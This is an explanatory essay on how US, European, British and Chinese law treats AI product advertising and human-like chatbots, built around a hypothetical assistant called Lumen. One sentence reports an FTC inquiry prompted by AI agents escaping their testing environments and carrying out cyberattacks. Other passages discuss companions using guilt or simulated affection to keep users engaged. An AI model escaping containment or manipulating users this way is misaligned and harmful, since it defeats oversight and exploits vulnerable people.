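Scott Tucker ran a payday lending business that hid the true cost of its loans. A federal court ordered him to pay $1.27 billion, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the award.

The FTC had sued under Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go straight to court for a permanent injunction. For decades, lower courts had allowed it to collect refunds in the same case. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that an injunction stops future conduct, while a refund makes up for past conduct, and that Congress had dealt with refunds separately in Section 19. The conditions in Section 19 would be pointless if the agency could avoid them by suing under Section 13(b).

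Section 19 offers two ways to get money:

1. If the company broke a specific FTC rule, or a statute that Congress enforces in the same way, the agency can sue for refunds directly, within three years.
2. If the company broke only the general ban on deception, the agency must first win an order in its own administrative process and survive any appeal. It must then go to court and prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

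No FTC rule covers claims about what AI can do, so a case over sentence C would ordinarily have to take the second way. If Lumen's maker was careless but honest in publishing the 98% figure, the FTC could spend years winning the first case and still recover no money for subscribers.

The FTC could write a rule for AI claims, but Congress has made the agency's rulemaking slow, partly because it distrusted the agency. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) describes how the FTC proposed limits in 1978 on television advertising of sugary foods to children, and how Congress responded by curbing the agency's powers.

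A federal law on online subscriptions may offer a way round the problem. It requires sellers to disclose all material terms before taking payment details for a subscription that renews automatically, and it allows for refunds and penalties. The FTC relied partly on this law in its complaint against Cleo AI, a cash advance app, and according to Newsroom America the agency started sending customers more than $15.8 million in October 2026. That case concerned cash advances and cancellation rather than AI. But in 2021 the agency used the same law against MoviePass, a cinema subscription, for hiding limits on the service. One commissioner dissented, thinking this stretched the statute. If the FTC's reading holds, a company that sells an AI assistant by subscription and conceals how badly the assistant answers tenancy questions could owe refunds for a first offence.

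### What three settlements achieved

| Case | Sum in the orders | What the FTC collects |
|---|---|---|
| Growth Cave, January 2026 | $48,597,538 | Proceeds of a house, cars and accounts, plus $78,000 from two other defendants |
| Air AI, March 2026 | $18 million | $50,000 |
| CMG "Active Listening", August 2026 | $930,000 | $930,000 |

The FTC alleged that Growth Cave sold business opportunities with promises of large incomes and that customers lost nearly $50 million. The case was mainly about earnings, and exaggerated claims about AI were a minor part of it. The agency sued on 10 February 2025 and immediately asked for an asset freeze, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Other Relief*. The co-chief executives must now liquidate their assets, including a multimillion-dollar house,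 a Rolls-Royce and a Ferrari. Without a freeze, there might have been much less to sell. They are also barred from selling business opportunities and from making misleading claims about their use of AI.

Air AI's customers were entrepreneurs and small businesses. According to the FTC, the company misrepresented how well its services performed, how much buyers would earn and whether they could get their money back. The agency could seek money because it also relied on its rules for telemarketing and business opportunities. Neither set of rules would help subscribers who bought Lumen on a website. The court order suspends nearly all of the $18 million judgment because the defendants cannot pay, so they will hand over only about $50,000. Suspended judgments usually become payable in full if a defendant has lied about its finances, so the large figure has some purpose, but it is a poor guide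 to what victims receive.

Cox Media Group and two smaller firms sold local businesses a service called "Active Listening". They claimed that an algorithm picked up relevant conversations from people's smart devices, with consent, so that a business could target advertisements nearby. The FTC alleged that the service used no voice data and that the firms were reselling email lists bought from data brokers at a steep markup. It also said the service would have been illegal if it had worked, because accepting an app's compulsory terms is not consent to being overheard at home.

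CMG agreed to pay $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each, and the FTC (2026) confirmed the total of $930,000 when it finalized the orders in August. The agency did not allege that the firms had broken any specific rule, so after *AMG* it would have struggled to force them to pay. They presumably preferred paying to years of litigation. Of the three cases, this one has by far the smallest headline figure and is the only one in which the defendants are paying in full. According to PPC Land, the orders last 20 years. Each violation could cost up to $53,088.

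### Supplying someone else's sales pitch

CMG's two partners faced a second charge of giving CMG the means to deceive its customers through marketing materials, sales pitches and answers to customers' questions. Lawyers call this "means and instrumentalities" liability. It goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about clothing falsely labelled as wool. The manufacturer argued that it had deceived nobody because the shops knew the labels were false, but the Court held it responsible for giving the shops the means to deceive shoppers.

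Blaming its suppliers did not protect CMG either, and it paid 35 times as much as each of them. This should worry the many companies that sell AI products using figures from the developer whose model they license. If Lumen's maker gives housing charities a leaflet with "98%" on it, the maker is liable for the leaflet, and a charity that relies on it to sell Lumen may be liable too.

Deceived businesses make good witnesses because they keep contracts and emails. But they often fall outside consumer statutes that cover only personal purchases, and a judge dismissed one of Karl Kahn's claims against Anthropic for this reason. For a small firm that bought a useless voice agent, the FTC may be the most realistic public enforcer.

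### The Rytr order

The FTC has been much less willing to hold an AI company responsible for what its customers might write, and it reversed its position after the one time it tried.

Rytr sells a writing assistant with more than 40 tools for drafting anything from emails to song lyrics. Until 2024, these included "Testimonial & Review", which generated a finished review from a product name or a few keywords. For $29 a month, a user could generate unlimited reviews.

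In September 2024 the FTC voted three to two to charge Rytr with deception and unfairness. The majority alleged that Rytr's review generator added specific details unrelated to what the user had typed, so the reviews would almost certainly be false if posted, and that the tool had little or no legitimate use. Hogan Lovells reports an allegation that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, in some cases within a single month. Rytr settled, and the order that became final on 16 December 2024 banned it from offering any service for generating reviews.

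Ferguson (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected that the majority had not identified a single published review written with Rytr. He argued that supplier liability had traditionally covered two kinds of case, those where the supplier provides misleading sales material and those where the product is deceptive in itself or has no use except breaking the law, like the punch boards that manufacturers once made for illegal lotteries. Rytr's tool, like a pencil, could be used to write honest reviews as well as fake ones.

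For a product with both lawful and deceptive uses, Ferguson would require the government to show that the supplier knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would use it to deceive. His example was a watch company that licensed its trademark to a clock seller, learned that the seller was using it to mislead buyers, and did nothing. He drew the same principle from copyright law. The Supreme Court had protected the makers of video recorders in 1984 because people could use them lawfully, but in 2005 it ruled against file-sharing companies that had promoted piracy. Ferguson warned that the majority's theory would let the agency ban Microsoft Word. On the same day, he supported the case against DoNotPay, which had made false claims about its own product.

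By the following year Ferguson was chairman. In July 2025 the White House told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation, and Inside Privacy calls Rytr the first result. In the FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, issued in December 2025 with Rytr's consent, the agency largely adopted the dissent. It recognised three situations in which a supplier can be liable:

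- The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material.
- The product is inherently deceptive.
- The supplier knows or has reason to know that the customer will use the product to break Section 5.

The agency found that the Rytr complaint fitted none of them. It also rejected the unfairness charge because the complaint had not shown that the tool injured anyone or that any harm outweighed the benefits. The order lasted one year instead of the usual 20.

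Ferguson was right that the majority needed evidence of at least one published fake review and that a ban on the tool went too far. But the pencil is a weak comparison, because a pencil doesn't invent a happy customer's experience. The third situation also fits some of Rytr's subscribers better than the FTC admitted. The agency said they had generated "hundreds or even thousands of reviews", though it found no sign that Rytr knew what the reviews were for. Nobody would need thousands of drafts to write honest reviews. With more investigation, the FTC might have justified a narrower order requiring Rytr to cut off such accounts. It can also pursue the people who post the reviews, under a rule in force since October 2024 that bans fake reviews and carries penalties.

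The decision leaves companies fully responsible for what they say about their products. The law firm Wiggin and Dana quotes the agency's promise to keep pursuing those who "deceive consumers about the capabilities of their generative AI". Lumen's maker breaks the law if it advertises a false accuracy figure. But if a landlord uses Lumen to write a misleading letter to a tenant, only the landlord breaks the law, unless the maker had reason to expect such use.

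A case in which an AI agent deceives someone while carrying out its owner's instructions is different, because no independent customer stands between the company and the harm. Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, reports that in September 2026 Ferguson criticised human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability, and compared an agent to a tool that does what someone tells it to do. The FTC is therefore unlikely to treat an agent as independent of the company, even if the company markets it that way.

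### Whether enforcement deters

Nobody appears to have measured whether the FTC's cases have made other companies' AI advertising more accurate. Judging by the amounts alone, the effect on fraudsters is probably limited. If Air AI's $18 million judgment roughly matches what its customers lost, a similar seller who saw a one in five chance of the same outcome would expect to pay about six cents for every $100 taken. The threat of losing a house or being banned for life is a stronger deterrent, but only for people who still own something or want to stay in the business.

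An FTC order matters more to a company that will still exist in ten years. In 2019 Facebook paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken a 2012 FTC order on privacy. The agency's orders therefore probably have the most force against large developers. However, it does not appear to have obtained one against any of them over a capability claim. DoNotPay, Workado and Evolv are all much smaller than OpenAI or Google. The FTC has two commissioners and three empty seats, and the large companies have the lawyers to fight a case.

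For now the large developers mostly face private and state suits, such as the eight states' cases against OpenAI. These can involve large sums, but Apple's $250 million settlement was less than the company earned in an average day in its 2025 financial year. Apple may care more about the embarrassment, or about the free software updates that the buyers also counted among the settlement's benefits (Berg, 2026, *Apple Reaches $250M Deal Over Claims It Overhyped IPhone AI*).

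This could change. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* describes an inquiry that began in the summer of 2026, after AI agents escaped their testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. The inquiry concerns safety rather than advertising, but if a company promised safeguards it did not use, the FTC would have an ordinary deception case. Zweifel-Keegan thinks the FTC could also enforce the safety commitments leading developers made at the White House that September.

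The FTC defends its record as protection for the market. When it announced the Growth Cave settlement, Christopher Mufarrige, who heads its consumer protection bureau, said the agency was "protecting our markets from dishonest actors". The economic reasoning is sound. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed that when buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones, they offer less for all of them, and the owners of good cars stop selling. Gartner noticed something similar in 2017, when confused buyers were putting off AI purchases. A bakery that paid for a voice agent that couldn't take orders may well refuse the next one, even if it works.

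That argument supports cases like Air AI better than cases like Growth Cave, whose victims were paying for a promised income rather than software. It also implies that the FTC should focus more on claims by the companies with the most customers. A false benchmark claim from a leading developer would mislead far more buyers, and take more business from honest rivals, than anything these defendants advertised.

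### Choosing a route against Lumen

A rival that mainly wants sentence C removed should probably go to NAD first. NAD won't take a claim that is already in litigation, so suing first would rule that out. If Lumen's maker refuses to take part, NAD can refer the matter to the FTC. NAD's procedures forbid the rival from using a win in its own advertising. The rival should sue only if it has rerun the test and can show lost sales.

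Whether subscribers can bring a class action depends first on the terms of service. If the terms allow one, a court will probably measure the loss by how much less people would have paid had they known the truth. If a survey puts that at $3 a month, the 50,000 subscribers lost $1.8 million in the year. After lawyers take a third, each subscriber would get $24 if everyone claimed. A state could threaten a much larger penalty. California's maximum is $2,500 a violation, so if 8,000 subscribers live there and a court counts one violation for each, the limit is $20 million. A judge would almost certainly set a far lower sum for a small company that made one careless claim.

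None of this helps the tenant with a hearing next week, so whoever brings the case should ask early for a right to cancel and an email to every subscriber with the corrected figure, including the 82% score on tenancy questions. The FTC required DoNotPay to notify past subscribers and obtained cancellation rights for some of Evolv's school customers. The email would cost Lumen's maker almost nothing, so the company might agree to send it before the parties argue about money.

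## How European, British and Chinese rules differ

Suppose Lumen's maker starts selling the assistant in Paris, Manchester and Shanghai with the same five sentences. European and British regulators would begin much as the FTC does, by asking what the advertisement conveys and whether it is true. They can fine a company for a first offence, which the FTC usually cannot. Chinese regulators also police false advertising, but they have separate rules for products that keep up an emotional relationship with the user.

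### Misleading claims in European consumer law

The main European Union law on advertising to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each of the 27 member states has written into its own law. An advertisement misleads by action if it contains false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even if every statement is correct. It misleads by omission if it leaves out something the consumer needs to know. In either case the advertisement must also be likely to lead to a decision the consumer would not otherwise have made, which is close to the American idea of materiality.

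The average consumer is "reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect". The directive's preamble says this is not a statistical test, so a judge can decide how that consumer would read "Lumen understands what you mean" without a survey, though courts may order one. The FTC, by contrast, can win by showing that a significant minority of reasonable consumers would be misled. The European test therefore probably favours the advertiser when most people take a claim as a figure of speech and some take it literally.

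The directive also protects "the common and legitimate advertising practice" of making exaggerated statements or statements not meant literally. It sets no test for recognising them, so a court applies the average-consumer standard. Sentence A, "The most helpful AI ever made", would probably be allowed on a poster, as it would under the American puffery rules.

For factual claims, the directive requires member states to let their courts or authorities demand evidence from the trader. If the evidence is missing or too weak, they can treat the claim as inaccurate, so the regulator does not have to prove that 98% is wrong. But the directive does not require the trader to have held the evidence on the day it published. A company that published an untested figure which later proved right would have broken the FTC's rule but might well escape liability in Europe. National courts can be stricter.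 German courts, for example, expect an advertiser to have its proof before it makes a health claim.

Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, has used these rules against an AI developer. In June 2025 it opened a case against DeepSeek for failing to warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make up information, and it closed the case in early 2026 after the company promised better warnings. Because the case concerned an omission, the authority did not need to challenge a specific marketing claim. The FTC's accuracy proposal does not cover chatbot errors of this kind.

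The directive covers only dealings with consumers. A small firm that bought a useless voice agent would have to rely on its contract or on a more limited directive about advertising between businesses, whereas Section 5 protects it directly.

### Telling people they are talking to AI

The EU's AI Act deals with personhood more directly. Article 50(1) requires a company that offers an interactive AI system to design it so that people know they are dealing with AI. Lumen's maker would have this duty even though it operates from the United States and licenses its model, because it sells the system under its own name.

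The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that a company must tell people explicitly that they are dealing with something artificial and not human. Calling the product an "assistant" is too vague. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough on its own, and neither is "this system uses LLMs", which names a technology without explaining what it means for the user.

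One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough. The European Commission thinks periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in riskier settings, such as legal assistance and AI companions, and Lumen offers both. Lumen must also disclose that it is AI whenever someone asks about its nature or the conversation suggests that they are confused.

The Act requires no notice where it is obvious that a person is interacting with AI. The guidelines limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the likely audience. The exception covers a coding tool sold only to professional developers but not a chatbot open to the general public, which children and people with little experience of AI may use. The Act is stricter than California's SB 243, which requires operators to notify adults only when a reasonable person would be misled. It also covers ordinary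 customer-service bots, which several American laws on companion chatbots exempt.

The guidelines also cover services that mix AI and human work, as Lumen does when contractors correct some of its answers. An answer needs no AI notice if a person properly reviews it and sends it as the user's main correspondent, but the mere possibility that a person might step in does not remove the duty. Article 50 doesn't require a company to disclose that people are doing work it credits to software, so a consumer misled by sentence E would have to use ordinary advertising law.

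Article 50 also does nothing to stop a chatbot from adding that it loves the user. An operator can comply with a banner saying "You are talking to AI" above an hour of simulated affection. For that, the relevant provision is Article 5, which bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. All of these conditions must hold:

- the technique materially distorts behaviour by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision
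- the person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A related ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. An AI companion that used guilt to keep a suicidal teenager from logging off might meet that threshold. Using guilt to sell a $10 upgrade probably would not, although consumer law on aggressive selling could still apply.

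*Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, a paper from the European Policy Centre think tank, argues that existing EU law has many of the right principles but will be hard to enforce because much of the harm happens in private conversations. It adds that studying these harms in a clinic would legally make the chatbot a medical device, which blocks the evidence regulators need. Perhaps because of these obstacles, one of the larger European penalties against a companion company came through privacy law. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million over Replika, citing its handling of personal data and its lack of age checks.

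#### What applies in December 2026

European lawmakers postponed part of the AI Act this summer, but not the chatbot rules. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a note by the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk systems, with only a narrow exception for the transparency rules. That exception ended on 2 December. According to the law firm Reed Smith, a new ban on AI that makes non-consensual deepfakes was due to start the same day.

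| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | In force through national laws | Varies; at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned in coordinated cross-border cases |
| AI Act, Article 5: manipulative AI | Applied from February 2025; the Commission's AI Office and national authorities began enforcing in August 2026 | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
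| AI Act, Article 50(1): telling people it is AI | In force since 2 August 2026 | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, Article 50(2): machine-readable marks on AI output | In force since 2 August 2026, and since 2 December for older systems | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act: most duties for high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027 | Not yet applicable |
| Digital Fairness Act | Proposal only | 6% of worldwide turnover, if adopted |

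The AI Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. Anyone can complain to the authorities under the Act, even if they have not used the product or lost money.

The last row of the table lists the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, which would replace the directive with a regulation that has the same substance but applies directly in every member state. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), enforcement is the more important reason for the change, because the Commission wants to investigate and fine companies itself in the largest cases and can only police rules that apply directly.

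One small passage of the proposal would help regulators with personhood claims. Under the directive, a practice aimed at vulnerable people is judged by how an average member of that group would respond, and vulnerability is defined by infirmity, age or credulity. Loneliness doesn't fit easily into any of these. The new text would add "any specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. That wording would give a recently widowed person who talks to Lumen every night a much stronger claim to protection. The proposal would also ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate, whatever kind of trader runs them.

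The proposed EU Digital Fairness Act is not close to becoming law. Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to take positions, and the rules would start to apply a year after adoption takes effect. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect people well when they deal with AI agents.

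### Fines and rulings in Britain

Britain kept the substance of the European directive when it left the EU, then rewrote it in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. The new consumer rules took effect in April 2025. The biggest change is that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can now rule that a company broke consumer law, where before it had to take the company to court. It can also fine the company up to £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and order it to compensate customers. The company can appeal to a court.

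The CMA opened its first eight cases under these powers in November 2025, and they concerned online pricing, not AI. But the Act suits companion products fairly well, because its list of factors that can make consumers vulnerable includes their circumstances as well as their age, health and credulity. British law therefore already has wording similar to what Brussels has just proposed.

Most complaints about a single advertisement go to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), an industry-funded body that resembles NAD but gets far more of its cases from the public. It cannot impose fines, but it publishes its rulings, tells advertisers to withdraw advertisements, and can refer those who refuse to public enforcers. Its code requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for objective claims before they publish. This timing requirement matches the FTC's and is stricter than the European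 directive's. The code allows obvious exaggerations that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, as long as they do not materially mislead.

In early 2026, Britain's Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) banned a YouTube advertisement for PixVideo, an AI video editor, that put the words "Erase anything" with before-and-after pictures of a young woman. The ASA thought the advertisement implied that people could use the app to remove a woman's clothes, and found it irresponsible and offensive. It objected to the implied capability itself.

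The other ruling, from 2018, was against Babylon, a health company that also offered an AI symptom checker. Its advertising for a video-consultation service promised "See an NHS GP in minutes for free 24/7". The ASA found this misleading because the advertisement did not make clear that users would have to leave their existing doctor's practice. The claim was about access to human doctors, so the ruling is mainly useful as an example of an omission that matters to buyers. Neither case required the ASA to judge how well an AI system performed, and a complaint about a claim such as "98% accurate on legal questions" would be much harder for it to decide.

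Britain has gone further on names that suggest a vehicle can drive itself. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve terms such as "self-driving" for vehicles the government has authorised as able to drive themselves, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way likely to confuse people about whether they can. These offences depend on further regulations. California has a similar rule against misleading names for driving features, which it enforced against Tesla, but the British law lets ministers specify the restricted terms in advance. Britain has no general law like Article 50 requiring chatbots to disclose that they are AI.

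### China's rules on human-like services

China has the most specific national rules on AI products that act like people. The Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services* on 10 April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China that provide continuous emotional interaction by using AI to imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and communication style.

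The draft in the Cyberspace Administration of China's consultation notice (2025) covered any emotional interaction, which could have included a customer-service bot that apologised warmly for a late parcel. The final text covers only "continuous" emotional interaction, and such bots fall outside the rules, according to Latham & Watkins.

By defining the service this way, Chinese regulators accept simulated emotion as a lawful product and supervise how companies supply it, so they don't have to decide whether the machine feels anything. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describe the Measures as the first Chinese rules concerned mainly with the risk that human-like behaviour induces people to do things. American states make a similar complaint, that OpenAI used simulated compassion to keep people talking, but they have to bring it under general consumer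 law.

The December draft required companies to tell users prominently that they were dealing with AI and not a person, to remind them if they showed signs of dependence, and to suggest a break after two hours of continuous use. Companies could not obstruct a user who wanted to leave, or design products with the goal of replacing social contact or fostering addiction. The draft also prohibited "emotional traps" that induced people to make unreasonable decisions. It has no legal force, so companies have to check each of these points against the April text. Regardless of the April text, separate Chinese rules in force since September 2025 require visible labels on text from chatbots that imitate human conversation.

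For minors, the final Measures regulate content as well as disclosure. *China regulates AI human-like interaction services to protect minors* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua carried in Macau Post Daily, says services may not generate content for minors that could encourage unsafe behaviour or trigger extreme emotional responses. The "extreme" standard is looser than New York's list, which bars even an unprompted question about a teenager's feelings, but it is harder for a company to apply in advance.

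The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), writing in a university journal, say that the Measures need better definitions of their core concepts, leave it unclear which company in the supply chain carries the duties, and identify vulnerable people by too simple a standard. They would separate direct from indirect providers and take users' mental state into account. Lumen's maker would want the distinction between providers settled, since it sells a companion that runs on someone else's model.

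#### False advertising in China

China regulates advertisements under a separate Advertising Law, which is stricter about boasts than American law. It forbids "best", "highest-level" and similar terms, with fines of 200,000 to 1 million yuan (very roughly $28,000 to $140,000). Sentence A would therefore be a serious risk in China. Enforcement guidance from 2023 relaxes the rule in some cases, such as when a company compares its own products, so "our most advanced model" is safer than "the most advanced model".

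The same law requires advertisers to give accurate data and state its source, so Lumen's maker would have to say where its 98% figure came from. A false advertisement normally brings a fine of three to five times what the company spent on it. Buyers can also sue under consumer law for three times the price they paid if the seller committed fraud.

Known penalties for false claims about AI are modest. In February 2026 China's market regulator publicised several cases of unfair competition in the AI industry. In one, the authorities had fined a Shanghai company about 63,000 yuan (roughly $9,000) for passing off its chatbot on the messaging app WeChat as the official Chinese version of ChatGPT. The false claim was about who made the product, which is much easier to check than what a product can do.

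### Sentences B and D abroad

| | B. "Lumen understands what you mean and reasons through your problem." | D. "Lumen cares how your day went." |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Needs evidence for the practical reading; a survey could make the human-like reading a problem | Probably puffery in a newspaper, riskier in an app for lonely people |
| European Union | Must produce evidence if an authority asks; the human-like reading probably fails as a figure of speech | Probably lawful exaggeration to the general public; Lumen must say it is AI and repeat it |
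| United Kingdom | Needs evidence before publication under the advertising code | Much as in the EU, without the AI notice; loneliness may count as a vulnerable circumstance |
| China | Must be true in its practical sense | Suggests that Lumen offers continuous emotional interaction, which would bring it under the Measures |

On sentence B the four systems mostly agree. In all of them, a company is fairly safe if it has tested Lumen on the muddled questions real customers ask, and exposed if it hasn't. The systems would differ if a survey found that, for example, 20% of readers took "understands" to mean that Lumen has something like a mind. The FTC could call that a significant minority and ask for evidence that doesn't exist. A European judge could accept the survey and still conclude that the average consumer was not deceived, because the other 80% did not read the word that way.

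Sentence D produces bigger differences, partly because the financial penalties differ. Suppose the $12 million a year that Lumen earned from subscribers in the earlier example is the company's whole turnover. If the company aimed D at isolated people who took it literally, the CMA could fine it up to $1.2 million for a first offence. A European authority could fine a company of this size up to 3% of turnover, or $360,000, for failing to tell users that Lumen is AI. The FTC could probably obtain only an order about future conduct unless the company agreed to pay.

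The other reason is that American states must fit both required notices and banned phrases within the First Amendment. European law protects commercial speech too, but courts there more readily accept proportionate limits for consumer protection, so companies have focused far more on what Article 50 means than on whether the EU may impose it. Chinese companies cannot bring a comparable court challenge.

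The suggested replacement for D, "Lumen asks about your day and remembers what you told it", works well in Paris and Manchester because the company can prove it. In Shanghai it could increase the company's legal risk. A regulator there might have dismissed "cares" as sales talk, but a product that asks about people's feelings every evening and builds on the answers sounds very much like the continuous emotional interaction the Measures describe. Lumen's maker could avoid the Measures only by changing the product, for instance by selling the legal assistant there without the evening conversation.

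## Writing a standard for describing what a model can do

Lumen's maker can now fix most of its advertisement, but only by checking each sentence against the rules on deception, securities and chatbots. A rival that skips these checks can keep calling its assistant "the most helpful AI ever made" until somebody challenges the claim. A standard written for AI products could set out in advance what both companies may say and what they must be able to show. Campaigners, legislators and developers have proposed several such standards, which would treat the advertisement's five sentences very differently.

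### Banned words

A Change.org petition from December 2025, *AI Marketing Regulations*, calls on American legislators to forbid companies from describing AI in terms that imply "consciousness, sentience, or human-like reasoning". It also calls for a disclaimer that the output comes from a machine without intent or understanding.

A list of banned words is easy to enforce because no one has to decide what understanding is. A regulator can search a website for "thinks" in seconds, and a company can tell before it publishes anything whether it would break the rule.

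The trouble with a list of banned words is that the same word can be accurate about one product and false about another. "Reasons" is a fair description, at least in the functional sense, of a model that solves new research mathematics. The petition objects even to "chain-of-thought" and "reasoning tokens", which are engineers' names for text a model produces on the way to an answer. Many developers charge for that text, so they need a name for it on the bill. Copywriters would also get round the list quickly by replacing "Lumen understands you" with "Lumen gets you".

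There is little evidence that the words do the harm the petition attributes to them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 Americans who read several pages about AI. Most read about either language models or recommendation systems, described in human-like or plainer wording. One human-like passage said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after the reading, the researchers asked about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. The wording made no substantial difference to the answers. A separate group did change their views after reading warnings about AI catastrophe, so the method could detect a change.

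Hou and colleagues did not ask whether a named product understands or cares about its user, and they leave open what repeated exposure might do. Their result is a good reason not to ban "thinks" from every web page, but it is much weaker evidence about how "Lumen cares" affects a lonely subscriber who reads it every evening.

A shorter list, limited to professional titles, is easier to defend because anyone can look up a licence. *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026), a model law drafted for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, contains one. The law covers advertising, the interface and the chatbot's own output. It bars any term implying that the output comes from, is endorsed by, or is equivalent to the work of a licensed professional such as a doctor, lawyer or accountant.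 It also bars companies from telling users that their chats are confidential.

The bill's weak point is the word "equivalent". Even if a fair blind trial showed that Lumen matched practising lawyers on consumer contracts, the bill would apparently stop its maker from saying so. The FTC's order against DoNotPay handles this better because it allows such a claim with competent evidence. Winters and colleagues say they wrote the bill to survive constitutional challenges, but a ban on claims shown to be true would be the hardest part to defend.

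Fairplay's *People-First Chatbot Act Introduced in US House* (2026) says that legislators in seven states had introduced versions of the bill by July, when Representatives Valerie Foushee and Greg Casar introduced a federal one. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that a New Jersey version, A5607, passed its first committee on 19 October and went to another. It would impose penalties of $5,000 a violation. It would also make providers liable for injuries even if they had taken all reasonable care, which goes far beyond advertising.

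### Products that seem conscious

In *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argues that developers could soon build a system that convincingly appears conscious, mostly from existing parts, including fluent language, long memory, an empathetic personality and claims to have experiences. He worries that people will believe the illusion and campaign for AI rights. He proposes restricting an idea rather than a list of words, so companies would neither claim nor encourage the belief that their AI is conscious. They would also agree on a declaration of what AI is and is not, and build in moments that break the illusion, "perhaps by law".

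Advertising law already covers most of Suleyman's first proposal, because no company has adequate evidence that its product is conscious. He writes that AIs "cannot be people – or moral beings", but he also says that the science of detecting consciousness in machines is in its infancy, so an industry declaration on those lines would go further than the evidence. His company's commercial position is also awkward, because he wants to build the most supportive AI companion imaginable, and the memory that makes a companion useful is on his list of things that make it seem conscious.

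Larissa Schiavo of Eleos, an organisation that works on AI welfare, argues in AI News' *Industry Reacts to Microsoft's Warning on Seemingly Conscious AI* for reducing the harm to users and studying model welfare at the same time. Anthropic takes a similar view. According to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*, the company thinks it is no longer responsible to rule out that models have experiences.

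A regulator could borrow the "emotional alignment" policy of the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Jeff Sebo, which Freire and colleagues discuss. Under this policy, a system should draw from its users the emotions that suit its real capacities and moral standing. The policy rules out both a program without feelings that makes people grieve for it and a being with feelings that is presented as a mere appliance. It gives no answer when nobody knows whether a system has feelings, and Freire and colleagues conclude that designers should then avoid interfaces that invite people to infer a mind from human-like behaviour.

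Suleyman would keep feelings out of AI advertising because he thinks AI has none, and Freire and colleagues would do so because nobody can tell whether it does. They disagree about whether a company should have to deny that its product feels anything. A rule that banned selling a product on its feelings but required no denial ought to be acceptable to both.

### Fixed notices

The People-First bill also requires a notice that the user is talking to a chatbot. It must appear before the first output, every hour after that and whenever someone asks, in type no smaller than the largest on the interface. Public Citizen's *Model Artificial Intelligence Legislation for State Lawmakers* gives people a right to know when they are dealing with a chatbot. A federal bill described in IBTimes UK's *New Law Could Force AI Chatbots To Admit They're Not Human* would require a notice at the start of a user's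 first conversation and again on request.

These notices cost almost nothing, and American courts most readily uphold rules like these, which require only plain statements of fact. But the notices correct only the mistaken belief that the product is a person. A tenant who already knows that Lumen is software learns nothing from the notice about whether it gets tenancy law right.

Babel, Saunderson and Rismani (2026), in *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, would put the message into the product's manner instead of a banner. They grade systems by what the systems claim about themselves:

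| Level | What the system claims | Where they think it might be acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing human | Robot vacuums, delivery robots |
| 1 | Some human-like features, with open reminders that it is a machine | Most applications |
| 2 | Goals of its own, left uncorrected ("I believe in you!") | Exercise coaching, children's learning |
| 3 | Emotions, desires or a lasting self | Rare emergencies, such as preventing a suicide |

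Lumen's sentence D belongs on level 3, and asking how someone's day went is not an emergency. Babel and colleagues admit a problem with their preferred level, since research casts doubt on whether a machine that keeps disclaiming agency makes a good tutor or companion. Companion companies will say that the reminders spoil their product. That is probably true for some users, and it is a real drawback of the rule.

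### Industry standards, or no new rule

One advantage of self-regulation is speed. NAD got Apple to change its Siri advertising within months, while the buyers' lawsuit took far longer. A private body can also recommend wording that a government could not constitutionally impose.

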